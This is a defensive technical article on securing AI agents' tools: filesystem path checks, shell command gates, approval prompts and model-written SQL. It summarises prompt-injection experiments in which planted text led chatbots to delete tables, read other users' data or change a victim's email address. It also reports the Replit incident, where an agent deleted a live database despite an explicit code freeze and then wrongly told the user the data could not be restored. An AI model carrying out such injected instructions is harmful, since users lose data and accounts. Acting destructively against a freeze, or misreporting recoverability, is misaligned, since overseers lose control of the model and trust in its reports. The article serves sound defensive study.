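*EscapeRoute*, by Beber of the security company Cymulate, describes two flaws in Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server, which was supposed to confine a model to certain directories. In one, the server tested whether the requested path began with the same characters as a permitted one, so permission for `/srv/reports` also covered the neighbouring directory `/srv/reports-private`.

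The other flaw concerned symbolic links, which are directory entries that point to files elsewhere. The server followed each link and raised an error if the target lay outside the permitted directories. However, the code that caught this error was written for files that did not exist yet. It checked only the directory that held the link and, if that directory was permitted, approved the request even though the target was not. Beber reported both flaws in March 2025, and Anthropic released a fix that July. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), a public vulnerability record, advises users to upgrade from versions before 0.6.4 or 2025.7.01.

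A sounder check resolves the path first, following every link and every "..", and then compares whole directory names:

```python
from pathlib import Path

REPORTS = Path("/srv/reports").resolve()

def report_path(name: str) -> Path:
    path = (REPORTS / name).resolve(strict=True)
    if not path.is_relative_to(REPORTS):
        raise ValueError("file is outside the reports directory")
    return path
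```

With `strict=True`, a missing file raises an error, so the function can't approve one by accident. The caller must open the path that the function returns, not the name it started with. There is still a small gap in which someone who can write to the directory might swap a file for a link between the check and the opening. The shop can close it by denying the assistant's account write access to the directory and read access to anything outside it.

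### Three ways to offer the tool

The shop could have given the model much more freedom. A raw shell tool would accept any command, and a list of permitted programs would let the model pick a program and write its arguments.

| Design | What the model writes | What the shop's code can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shell tool | A whole command line | The finished text, if the code can parse it exactly as the shell does | Anything the account is able to do |
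| List of permitted programs | A program's name and its arguments | The name, and the arguments only with separate rules for each program | An option that writes a file or starts another program |
| One handler per task | Values for named fields | The type, range and length of each value | A bug in the handler, or a valid request for the wrong data |

Trail of Bits calls the middle design "fundamentally flawed" without a sandbox. Developers put find, grep and git on such lists because these programs seem only to look things up. However, all three have options that do much more, and there are too many options and combinations to filter reliably. If a team must keep a list, the company advises cutting it drastically and comparing it regularly with public catalogues of ordinary programs that attackers can misuse.

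Its main recommendation is a sandbox. Where a sandbox isn't possible, it recommends one handler per tool, which calls the tool without a shell and puts "--" before the model's value. It ranks these handlers well above lists of permitted programs. It also advises developers to log every command that runs and to audit the code that runs them for argument injection.

This ranking makes sense for coding assistants, which need far more commands than anyone could write handlers for. The shop has three tasks, all known in advance, and a handler can enforce rules that a sandbox can't. A sandbox that lets grep read the log directory lets it read every log there, whereas the handler limits it to one day's log and 50 lines. The sandbox is still worth adding, in case the handler or grep has a bug.

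A separate handler for each task is not enough on its own. The two vulnerable functions in mcp-server-git were already narrow, as one compared versions and the other switched between them, but the way they passed on the value was unsafe.

### When to avoid a process altogether

The log search doesn't actually need grep. Python can read the file itself:

```python
from itertools import islice

with open(path, encoding="utf-8", errors="replace") as log:
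    hits = list(islice((line for line in log if phrase in line), 50))
```

This code has no options to inject, and nothing in it interprets the phrase. OWASP's *OS Command Injection Defense Cheat Sheet* recommends avoiding operating-system commands as the primary defence. For example, it suggests creating a directory with the language's own `mkdir()` function, which cannot be made to do anything else. The Python documentation also points to built-in replacements for many shell features, including file-name patterns and copying files.

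A separate program is preferable when it does something the programming language can't do, or does it much faster. Trail of Bits notes that developers choose tools such as grep because they are well tested and can be orders of magnitude faster than a home-made version. The speed difference would hardly matter for a company with a few megabytes of logs a day, but it might be reason enough to use the separate program for one with hundreds of gigabytes.

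Calling a library removes the risk only if the library does the work itself instead of running the command-line program. GitPython, a Python library for git, runs the git program. GCVE's *CWE-88* page includes an August 2026 advisory, since withdrawn as a duplicate, about GitPython functions that passed options to git without checking them, which let a caller overwrite arbitrary files. A developer who had switched from running git to calling GitPython would still have needed to check model-written values.

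## Deciding whether a whole shell command may run

When payments slow down at night, an engineer at the shop might ask the assistant to find out why, which can take commands that no handler covers. The shop therefore gives the engineers' version of the assistant a tool that runs shell commands written entirely by the model. These commands have no template to protect, so the harness has to check each one before passing it to the shell.

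Many agents that work in a terminal sort commands into three groups, as *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) explains. The harness first checks the command against a denylist of commands that must never run. If nothing matches, it checks an allowlist of commands that may run without approval. Everything else goes to a person or, in some newer designs, to a second model that judges the command. For example, a shop might let its agent read a log, forbid it to delete one, and have it ask an engineer before restarting the payment service.

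The shop takes a bigger risk when it leaves a harmful command off the denylist than when it leaves a harmless one off the allowlist, which only means an engineer has to answer one more question. The harmful command moves on to the rest of the gate, where a broad allowlist entry or a hurried engineer may let it through.

### What 1,709 denylists left out

Chen and Lin measured how often denylists have such gaps. They define a deny rule as a yes-or-no test on a command's name and arguments, so a match depends only on the command's form. The harm lies in its effect on the machine, and many commands with different forms can have the same effect. They therefore define an operation by the change it makes, such as a file ceasing to exist, and compare each list with all the commands that can make that change:

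```
blocked               the list stops at least one command that performs the operation
fully blocked         the list stops every command that performs it
incompletely blocked  the list stops some of them but not all
```

A denylist doesn't record what its author wanted to prevent, so Chen and Lin infer this from its contents. If a list stops several commands that print a password file, they assume the author wanted to keep that file from being printed. If it stops no command for some operation, they assume the author didn't mind the operation and don't count it against the list.

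The study covers seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the documentation for each command on a standard Debian Linux system and proposed arguments that might perform one of these operations. A validator then ran each proposal in a sandbox and checked the result. To test reading, for example, it put a newly generated string in a file and looked for that string in the command's output. To test deletion, it checked that the file was gone. When a proposal failed, the model received the error messages and had up to five chances to repair it. Running the commands was sensible because a second model judging the proposals could have made the same mistakes. The evaluation took three hours and cost $25.

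Chen and Lin applied the results to 1,709 denylists from GitHub, which contained 13,332 rules. (Their introduction gives the number of lists as 1,731, with the same number of rules.) Of the 1,709 lists, 1,000 were for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode and 136 for Codex. For each of the seven operations, Chen and Lin took the lists that blocked it at all and calculated the share that were incomplete, meaning that they missed at least one command. The shares ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%.

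Completing a list can take a great many additions:

| Operation | Fewest commands to add | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Change owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |

The study's headline average of 217 additions is for reading alone. Closing a list's gaps for all the operations it blocked took 180 additions on average and 603 at most. Even then the list would be complete only for that Debian system, and installing another program could open a new gap.

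One cause is that the people who write the lists don't know all the commands. For most operations, less widely used commands were more likely to be missed. Another cause is that some commands are too useful to forbid. Commands that could perform several of the operations got past a median of 664 lists, against 281 for commands that could perform only one. Chen and Lin also tested whether list writers overlook commands whose abilities are obscure. They rejected this explanation because a popular set of short help pages described the relevant ability for most of the missed commands. But that test is weak, because a command whose help page mentions deletion is more likely to be able to delete.

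Lists written by experts also miss commands. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code, and it always sends calls to those programs to a judging model, even if the user has allowed them. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a standard utility that can also run arbitrary code, and they reported it to Anthropic.

The researchers call their figures a lower bound because the model can't have come up with every command. That holds only if they correctly inferred what each list was meant to block. Someone who forbids one drastic form of deletion may be content to allow ordinary deletion, yet the study would count every other deletion command as a gap. Most of the lists came from small projects, and only 11 came from GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars. Popular projects did better on four of the seven operations, but the lowest rate in any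 popularity group was still above 44%. None of the seven operations involves the network, so the study does not measure how well denylists prevent data from leaving the machine.

### When the filter and the shell disagree

Chen and Lin assumed that every rule matched as its author intended. In practice, many filters search the raw line for forbidden words or patterns, but the shell splits and expands that line before running it, so what runs can differ from the text the filter checked. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that a survey by the security company Adversa AI found this mismatch in nearly all the agents it examined.

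According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-113663* (2026), a vulnerability page published on 5 November, the filter in the shell adapter of ag2, an open-source project for building agents, did not block newline and carriage-return characters. A shell ends a command at a line break, so an attacker could add a command of their own. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and affects versions from 0.13.2 until the fix in 1.1.1. OffSeq had no evidence of exploitation on the day of publication.

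The page classifies the flaw as both command injection and CWE-184, the category for protections that rely on an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page records 451 vulnerabilities of that kind. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, similarly judged that the denylist of text patterns in ms-agent, an agent framework from ModelScope, was insufficient to prevent command injection.

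Allowlists fail in the same way when they test raw text. PraisonAI, another agent framework, had a helper that checked whether a line began with an allowed command and then passed the whole line to a shell. According to an advisory in GitLab's database, a second command could follow the first without any check. Network-AI, which coordinates several agents, matched the whole line against patterns such as "git followed by anything". *CVE-2026-54051*, a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, notes that "anything" could include a separator and another command.

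Network-AI's developers fixed this by splitting the line into a program and its arguments first, rejecting any shell operator outside quotation marks, and starting the program without a shell. A simple version in Python might look like this:

```python
import shlex, subprocess

ALLOWED = {"grep": "/usr/bin/grep", "tail": "/usr/bin/tail"}

def run_allowed(line: str) -> str:
    args = shlex.split(line)
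    if not args or args[0] not in ALLOWED:
        raise PermissionError("this command needs approval")
    command = [ALLOWED[args[0]], *args[1:]]
    return subprocess.run(command, capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=10).stdout
```

The function checks the first item of a list and then runs that same list without a shell, so the model can no longer use pipes or redirections. Because the function accepts any argument, the shop would still need separate rules for each program's options.

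A gate that has to support pipes needs to parse the line much as the shell would. The repair to Omnigent described in SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-62676* is a fair outline of the steps. The gate first removes wrappers, which are programs that start another program, for example with a time limit. It splits the line wherever an operator joins two commands and looks inside nested commands. Then it judges each part separately. Omnigent now denies commands that its parser doesn't recognise, which it used to allow.

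Parsing narrows the gap without closing it, because the parser is a second implementation of the shell's grammar and can have its own mistakes. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, one form of inline command took a path through the parser that never received the allowlist decision, according to Corgea's *OpenClaw* advisory. The maintainers of another agent, nanobot, traced five reports to how it validated commands with several segments, wrappers or comments, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-19243*. Parsing also can't reveal what a script contains. If the shop allows a command that runs its test suite, the command's effect depends on what the test files contain when it runs.

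### CARE: scoring a command before it runs

Checking program names against a list is a crude way to decide whether a parsed command may run, because the same program can be harmless when it reads a log and dangerous when it overwrites a system file. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) combines several kinds of evidence into a score. It works in three stages and never runs any part of the command while examining it.

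The first stage rewrites the command into a standard form. It removes wrappers, simplifies quotation marks and escape characters, and decodes some common disguises. It also keeps the original text so later rules can match either version.

The second stage parses the result into a tree and produces four scores between 0 and 1:

- **Meaning** starts from a base risk for the type of program and rises with risky options or targets.
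- **Path** depends on which files the command touches and how. Reading a system file scores low and writing to it scores high, while files that hold secrets score high in both cases.
- **Pattern** comes from 139 rules for known dangerous idioms, most of them based on public catalogues of attack techniques.
- **Structure** reflects suspicious nesting and commands the parser could not fully read.

CARE then adds them up with fixed weights:

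```
score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

below 0.15        allow
0.15 to 0.35      warn
0.35 or above     deny
```

With these weights, a command that raises only one of the three main scores needs at least 0.5 on it to draw a warning. Even a full 1 gives a total of 0.3, so an outright denial at this stage always requires two kinds of evidence. (CARE makes an exception for a command it can't parse that also contains high-risk words, which it denies at once.)

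The third stage deals with the warnings. CARE denies a command immediately if it matches a strong catalogued rule, belongs to a high-risk class with a high meaning score, writes to a protected path or touches a secret. It sends the remaining warnings and the evidence to a judging model, which must deny the command if unsure. In one of the team's examples, a command would have started a background program when the session ended. Its meaning score was 0.6 and the others were zero, so the total was 0.18. No fixed rule applied, so the command went to the judge, which denied it.

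Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones, and compared it with other guards, including the same judging model used on every command:

| Guard | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE without the judge | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE with the judge | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |
| Judging model on every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
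| Granite Guardian, an IBM safety model | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms |

CARE's F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous commands it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, was 85.64%. The average delay is small because only 23 of the 549 commands went to the judge. The slowest 1% took about 51 milliseconds or more, which an engineer waiting for a log search would not notice.

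In this test, the judge's only effect was to release three safe commands that copied files between machines, a difference too small to be statistically significant. CARE depended most on the meaning score, and without it caught only 42% of the dangerous commands. Removing the tree and its structural score reduced the share only to 73%, perhaps because few commands in this set were written to confuse a parser.

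The results were worse on data from outside the main test. On three such collections, CARE with the judge blocked between 8% and 13% of safe commands. The team also had a model write 600 commands in response to harmful requests and ran them in a sandbox. With no guard, about 75% ran successfully. CARE without the judge reduced this to 37%, but adding the judge raised it to 52.5%, because the judge approved many commands that the scores had flagged. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because the same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, both wrote and judged the commands. The judging model should probably be different from the agent's, although the team did not test whether that helps.

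If 1% of the engineers' commands were dangerous, the team estimates that in 10,000 commands CARE would stop 76 dangerous ones, miss 24 and block about 90 safe ones, so more than half of the commands it blocked would be safe. At the false-alarm rates on the outside data, it would block roughly 800 to 1,300 safe commands. With a 24% miss rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 75% of the time. CARE judges each command alone, so it can't detect a series of steps that are harmful only in combination. The paper describes it as partial risk reduction, to be used along with a sandbox.

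### Sema Code: different permissions for different actions

*Sema Code* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) describes an open framework for coding agents that divides actions into four types. Each type has its own permission rule, because a file edit is easier to undo than a shell command.

| Action | When it runs without a question | How long an approval can last |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Editing is already switched on | The session |
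| Run a shell command | Every part is on the allowlist | The project |
| Use a skill, a file of instructions that changes how the agent works | The user has approved that skill | The project |
| Call an outside tool through MCP | The user has approved that tool | The project |

For shell commands, the harness splits the line at each operator and looks up the head of every part, meaning the words it begins with, in an allowlist *W*:

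```
allow(c₁ ∘ c₂ ∘ … ∘ cₚ)   if and only if   head(cᵢ) is in W for every i
```

Here ∘ stands for any operator that joins commands. PraisonAI's helper in effect tested only the first head. If a line searches a log and pipes the result to a sorting program, Sema Code runs the line automatically only when both programs are on the list.

If any part is missing from the list, the harness prepares to ask the user, but a model analyses the line first. The model breaks the command into parts and looks for known injection patterns. If it finds one, the harness either adds a strong warning to the request or denies the command without asking. This order is sensible because the user can see the analysis when deciding. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model will miss some attacks and that each analysis adds a delay. They evaluated whether one engine could serve several products but did not benchmark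 the permission checks separately, so there is no accuracy figure to compare with CARE's.

The agent pauses until the user responds. The user can allow the command once, allow it for the whole project, reject it and stop the task, or send a written correction for the model to take into account. Corrections are useful because an engineer often agrees with the purpose of a command but not with how the model wrote it. Project-wide permission is riskier because the formula tests only heads, not the remaining arguments, so approving a program for one harmless use could also allow a harmful use later.

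### What a person approves

Human approval works only if the person reads the request. Chen and Lin, citing Anthropic's post about Claude Code's auto mode, report that users accept 93% of approval requests. They conclude that people approve almost anything, so the list of commands needing approval becomes in practice a second allowlist. That would leave the denylist as the only real barrier.

The figure alone doesn't establish this. Most commands that an agent proposes are probably harmless, and if one in a hundred were dangerous, a reviewer who never made a mistake would approve 99% of all commands. An overall acceptance rate doesn't show how often people approve the dangerous ones, which is what matters. Still, someone who has approved forty harmless requests in a row is likely to read the next one less carefully. The shop can reduce the number of requests by writing handlers for common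 tasks and allowing narrow, read-only commands, so that the remaining requests are rare enough to get attention. A judging model doesn't get tired, but the CARE results show that one can readily approve the wrong commands.

An approval also has to apply to exactly what runs. KIberblick's German article *Coding-Agenten* (October 2026) describes five security advisories in four days that involved the same fault. The check that decided whether an agent needed permission examined something other than what the agent then ran.

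To prevent this, the harness can parse the command once, store the program's full path and list of arguments, show the engineer that stored version and run the same one. The stored request should include the working directory, because a relative file name can refer to different files in different directories, and the environment variables, which can change how a program behaves. GCVE's page includes a July 2026 flaw in OpenClaw, where a filter missed variables that interpreters read when they start. If the command runs a script, the harness should also record a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and check it again just before running. Any difference should cancel the approval, because otherwise the server could run a different version of the script from the one the engineer approved.

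The text on the engineer's screen must also match the stored command. Terminals interpret some character sequences as instructions to change colours, move the cursor or erase text. OSV's *CVE-2026-35651* (2026) records that OpenClaw versions 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24 let such sequences pass from a tool's title into approval prompts and permission logs, where they could falsify what a person saw.

The remedy is to encode the text for the screen, just as a handler encodes a value for a shell. Every control character should appear as a visible code. In Python, the built-in function `repr` does this for a whole list of arguments:

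```python
print(repr(["/usr/bin/grep", "-F", "declined; retry later", "app.log"]))
```

Each argument appears in its own quotation marks, so the engineer can tell that the semicolon belongs to the search phrase and doesn't separate two commands. A line break appears as `\n` and the character that begins most terminal sequences as `\x1b`. The harness should encode everything else in the prompt the same way, including tool names, file names and any explanation from the model, and should log the encoded text. It should also mark the model's explanation clearly, because the model can describe a command wrongly even when every character of the command is visible.

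## Model-written database queries

The shop's assistant also queries a database. Parameterisation protects the queries the developer wrote, but when the model writes the whole query, the shop has to restrict what any query can read or change.

### How a parameterised query works

Suppose a member of staff asks for all orders from a customer called O'Brien. A careless handler inserts the surname into the text of the query:

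```python
cursor.execute(f"SELECT order_id FROM orders WHERE surname = '{surname}'")
```

The apostrophe then breaks the query. The parameterised version looks similar but avoids this:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT order_id FROM orders WHERE surname = %s", (surname,))
```

Here the database parses the query while `%s` is still an empty placeholder, which fixes the table it will read, the columns it will return and the condition a row has to meet. The surname arrives separately, and the database compares it with the stored surnames without parsing it. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains that even SQL commands in the value can't change what the query does. Stored procedures, which are queries saved in the database under a name, work equally well as long as they don't assemble new SQL from their inputs. OWASP strongly discourages escaping special characters instead, because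 the rules differ between databases and nobody can guarantee that escaping stops every injection.

A placeholder can stand for a value, but not for a table name, column name or sort direction. OWASP advises developers to take these parts from their own code, for example by accepting a yes-or-no field and using it to choose between ascending and descending order.

### Where the advice to parameterise applies

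OWASP's advice to parameterise every database operation that involves model output is right whenever the model supplies a value, such as a surname, a date or an order number. It can't be followed when the model supplies the query:

```python
cursor.execute(model_query)
```

If the handler sent the whole query as a parameter, the database would treat it as text and never run it. The harness could instead ask the model for a query with placeholders and a separate list of values. This is worth doing because an apostrophe in a name like O'Brien would no longer break the query, but the model would still choose the tables, columns and conditions.

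The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises against executing model-written SQL directly and recommends using parameterised queries and strict query builders where possible. A query builder is code that assembles SQL from a limited set of choices. For example, a manager's question about November's refunds could become a call with three fields (what to count, how to group it and which month), and the shop's code would use those fields to write the query.

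### The 2023 experiments

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2025) was the first study of this problem. The experiments date from 2023 and used version 0.0.189 of LangChain, a framework that connects models to other software. The team built a small job-advert site with a chatbot that turned questions into SQL. The chatbot's database login could run any statement on any table, so the model was the only safeguard.

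LangChain offered one kind of chatbot that ran a single query per question and another that could run several. The team tried each attack 30 times with GPT-3.5:

| Attack | Single query | Several queries |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | 100% | 100% |
| Change another user's record | 100% | 100% |
| Read the whole table of users | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a table despite a rule against changes | 100% | 100% |
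| Read another user's data despite a privacy rule | 100% | 100% |
| Alter an honest user's answer through planted text | 100% | 60% |
| Change a victim's email address through planted text | Not possible | 100% |

The first three attacks took no skill, because LangChain's standard prompt contained no restrictions and the model wrote whatever query the user requested. The team then added rules, including a privacy rule that gave the model the user's number and told it to return only that user's data. When user 1 simply asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query that required a row to match both user numbers, so it returned nothing. But the rule failed when the user claimed to be somebody else, because the model could identify the user only from text.

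In the last two attacks, the attacker put the text in a job advert and waited for an honest user to ask about adverts. The email attack needed one query to change the victim's email address and another to answer the user's question, so that nothing looked wrong. Changing the address would have let the attacker take over the victim's account.

The team repeated the attacks on six other models. Guanaco and Tulu were too unreliable for the multi-query chatbot. On the remaining models (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Vicuna), every attack worked except the email change, which failed on GPT-4. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 did change the address, but they either revealed this in the answer or repeated the change endlessly.

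Pedro and colleagues then tested four defences on the software of an online bookshop, with about two million reviews in its database:

| Defence | Attacks it stopped | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only database login | All four that changed the database | Negligible |
| Query rewriting | Both that read other users' data | 1.87 ms |
| Loading the user's own data into the prompt beforehand | The same two | 0.7 ms |
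| A second model that inspects query results | Both that used planted text | About 0.4 s |

Query rewriting replaces each mention of a sensitive table with a smaller query that selects only the current user's rows. Applied to the shop's orders, it would turn `SELECT total FROM orders` into this:

```sql
SELECT total FROM (
  SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 17
) AS orders_alias
```

The outer query can only select from customer 17's orders, whatever query the model writes. This works as long as the rewriting code, which the team wrote itself, finds every mention of the table.

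Only the second model stopped planted text from altering an answer. The query in that attack was harmless, since it read the adverts as the user had asked, and the damage came from their contents. The team calls this defence partial because an attacker could fool the second model too. The success of all four defences is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they were tested against fixed attacks that nobody adapted to them. This limitation matters a good deal for the second model but hardly at all for the read-only login, which the database enforces whatever the attacker writes.

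### What had changed by 2026

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, August 2026) covers SQL injection, script injection into web pages, template injection, command injection, access to other people's records, forged browser requests, unsafe XML parsing and server-side request forgery. Like MITRE, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian see the model mostly as a new way to exploit known types of weakness.

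The authors tried attacks similar to the 2023 ones on newer models, but none worked. They didn't try to improve the attacks, so this shows only that the old wording had stopped working, not that model-written SQL had become safe. Their own experiment tested request forgery. They built TicketOracle, a concert site whose assistant had one tool, which fetched any web address the model gave it. The assistant's server could reach the site's administrative pages, which an attacker could not reach directly.

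In April 2026 they ran ten trials of each attack on seven models. Four attacks came directly from the user, and a fifth came through a planted concert review. They then added a list of permitted addresses to the system prompt, with an instruction to refuse all others. No direct attack succeeded after that, but the planted review still worked on one model:

| Model | Direct attacks, no list (of 40) | Planted review, no list (of 10) | Planted review, with list (of 10) |
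|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the same rule amplified the attack on Llama while blocking it on gpt-oss. But the attacker's text also changed between the two versions, since it had to explain away the new list, so the rule may not have caused the rise. The ten trials were also not independent, because they took place within one conversation. The difference between models is much clearer, since the application was equally insecure in every test and the attacks' success rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

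Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian analyze SQL but don't run an experiment on it. When the model writes the query's structure, they recommend read-only logins, a list of permitted tables, and parsing the query to reject destructive operations.

### Customer 17 asks for her orders

A model that resists every attack can still forget a condition. Suppose the shop has 50,000 orders, four of which belong to customer 17. She asks to see her orders, and the model writes:

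```sql
SELECT order_id, placed_on, total, address
FROM orders ORDER BY placed_on DESC;
```

The query is valid and answers the question, except that it lacks `WHERE customer_id = 17`. Here is what the database would return to the harness under each control, used alone:

| Control | Orders returned | Belonging to other customers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 49,996 |
| Fixed query | 4 | 0 |
| Parser that allows one SELECT on listed tables | 50,000 | 49,996 |
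| Read-only login | 50,000 | 49,996 |
| View without addresses | 50,000, without addresses | 49,996 |
| Row-level security | 4 | 0 |
| Limits of 2 seconds and 100 rows | 100 | At least 96 |

The controls run roughly from the one that leaves the model the least freedom to the one that leaves it the most.

**Fixed queries.** The strongest choice is not to let the model write SQL at all. The developer writes the query and offers it as a tool:

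```python
def my_orders(session, newest_first: bool = True):
    direction = "DESC" if newest_first else "ASC"
    cursor.execute(
        "SELECT order_id, placed_on, total FROM orders "
        f"WHERE customer_id = %s ORDER BY placed_on {direction} LIMIT 20",
        (session.customer_id,))
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

The model supplies only `newest_first`. The customer number comes from her login session, so the model cannot omit or change it. The shop can enforce the same arrangement in the database by saving its queries as stored procedures and allowing the assistant's login to run only those.

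A fixed query without the customer condition would be no safer than the model's query. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a public report of a chatbot that took an order number from the conversation and looked it up without checking who owned the order. The order numbers had six digits and followed a predictable pattern, and the chatbot gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses. Query parameters would not have prevented this, because every order number was a legitimate value.

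**Parsing the query.** Managers ask questions that nobody anticipated, so their version of the assistant may need model-written SQL. The harness can parse each query into a tree and inspect that. This example uses sqlglot, a Python library that parses SQL:

```python
import sqlglot
from sqlglot import exp

TABLES = {"orders", "products"}
FORBIDDEN = (exp.Insert, exp.Update, exp.Delete, exp.Merge, exp.Anonymous)

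def check_query(text: str) -> str:
    statements = sqlglot.parse(text, read="postgres")
    if len(statements) != 1 or not isinstance(statements[0], exp.Select):
        raise ValueError("only one SELECT statement is allowed")
    tree = statements[0]
    if tree.find(*FORBIDDEN):
        raise ValueError("this query contains a forbidden operation")
    if any(t.db or t.name not in TABLES for t in tree.find_all(exp.Table)):
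        raise ValueError("this query uses a table that is not permitted")
    return tree.sql(dialect="postgres")
```

The function searches the whole tree because PostgreSQL allows a deletion inside a larger query that ends in a SELECT, which a check of the first word could miss. Rejecting `exp.Anonymous`, which represents functions the library doesn't recognise, is a rough way to exclude functions that read server files or change settings. A list of permitted functions would be stricter. The last line regenerates the query from the tree, so the database receives the parsed version rather than the model's original text.

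Customer 17's query passes all these checks. A parser can easily detect a forbidden statement, but it can detect a missing condition only if it has a rule specifying which conditions each table requires. Such a rule is hard to get right, because the model could include the required condition but join it to another with OR.

**A read-only login.** The database can refuse changes itself if the assistant's login has only the right to read:

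```sql
CREATE ROLE assistant LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders, products TO assistant;
```

PostgreSQL then rejects any attempt by this login to delete or change an order, even if the parser missed it. OWASP recommends building up an account's rights from nothing, and rarely if ever giving an application account the right to create or delete. The shop should also check which stored functions the login can run, because some run with their creator's rights and could still make changes.

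The read-only login doesn't stop a query made for customer 17 from reading other customers' orders in the same table. PostgreSQL can also restrict a login to certain columns and, since 2016, to certain rows. Pedro and colleagues, who used PostgreSQL, understate these options when they say that database permissions work only on whole tables.

**Views.** A view is a saved query that behaves like a table. The shop can create one that leaves out names and addresses, and give the assistant access to the view instead of the table:

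```sql
CREATE VIEW order_summary AS
  SELECT order_id, product_id, placed_on, total, status FROM orders;
REVOKE SELECT ON orders FROM assistant;
GRANT SELECT ON order_summary TO assistant;
```

The query for customer 17 now fails because the login can't read `orders`. When the model retries with the view, it gets every order in the shop, without addresses. Showing this to customer 17 is still a leak, though a smaller one, but it is exactly the right data for a manager who wants to know which products sold best.

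**Row-level security.** Here the database attaches a condition to the table and applies it to every query:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders FOR SELECT TO assistant
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int);
```

Before running a query, the harness reads the customer number from the login session and stores it in the setting `app.customer_id` for that transaction. PostgreSQL then applies the condition the model left out and returns four orders. If the harness doesn't store a number, the query fails with an error, which is much better than returning everything. This does the same job as the query rewriting from 2023, but the database finds the mentions of the table instead of a home-made parser.

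The policy covers only `orders`, so the shop needs another for every table that holds customers' data. PostgreSQL doesn't apply policies to administrators or, by default, to the table's owner, so the assistant must not log in as either. A view normally reads its tables with the rights of the view's owner, so a view like `order_summary` can bypass the policy unless the developer creates it with the `security_invoker` option.

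The least obvious problem is that any session can change a setting of this kind, including through a function called inside a SELECT. If the model could run such a function, it could choose whose orders to read, and the shop would again depend on the model to write safe queries. `check_query` blocks this by allowing only a single SELECT and rejecting functions it doesn't recognise. The shop therefore still needs the parser alongside row-level security, unless each customer has her own database login, which is cumbersome with thousands of customers.

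**Time and row limits.** PostgreSQL can cancel any query that runs longer than a set time, and the harness can wrap the model's query in another that returns at most 100 rows. These limits keep a badly written query from slowing the shop's website and reduce how much data one mistake can reveal. Reading 50,000 orders takes well under two seconds, so the time limit would not stop this query. The row limit would not stop a query that adds up every customer's spending, because the result is a single row. The assistant could also repeat its query to get the next 100 rows.

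For customers, the shop should use the fixed query and add row-level security in case a developer makes a mistake in it. Customer 17's assistant will then never read the delivery notes on other people's orders. Managers' queries need the parser, the read-only login, a view without personal data and the limits. None of this stops text planted in a product review from altering an answer, since the assistant may have good reason to read reviews.

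### Deletions without an attacker

A query with a missing condition can reveal data, and an agent with write access can also destroy it. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, research by the security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved.

The best-known deletion happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who founded the business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. After nine days, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted a live database of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It had run destructive commands after some queries came back empty, even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself, as Fortune (2025) reported.

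The warnings were only instructions in the prompt, and nothing else enforced the freeze. Replit used one database for both development and live data, so an agent that needed to change test tables could also delete real ones. Keeping the test data in a separate database and giving the agent a read-only login for the live data would have stopped the deletion. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that separation, along with better recovery and a mode for planning without making changes.

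According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. The agent can still affect the live database when a user publishes an application, because Replit then applies the agent's structural changes from the development database to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it was a rename, the data in that column is lost.

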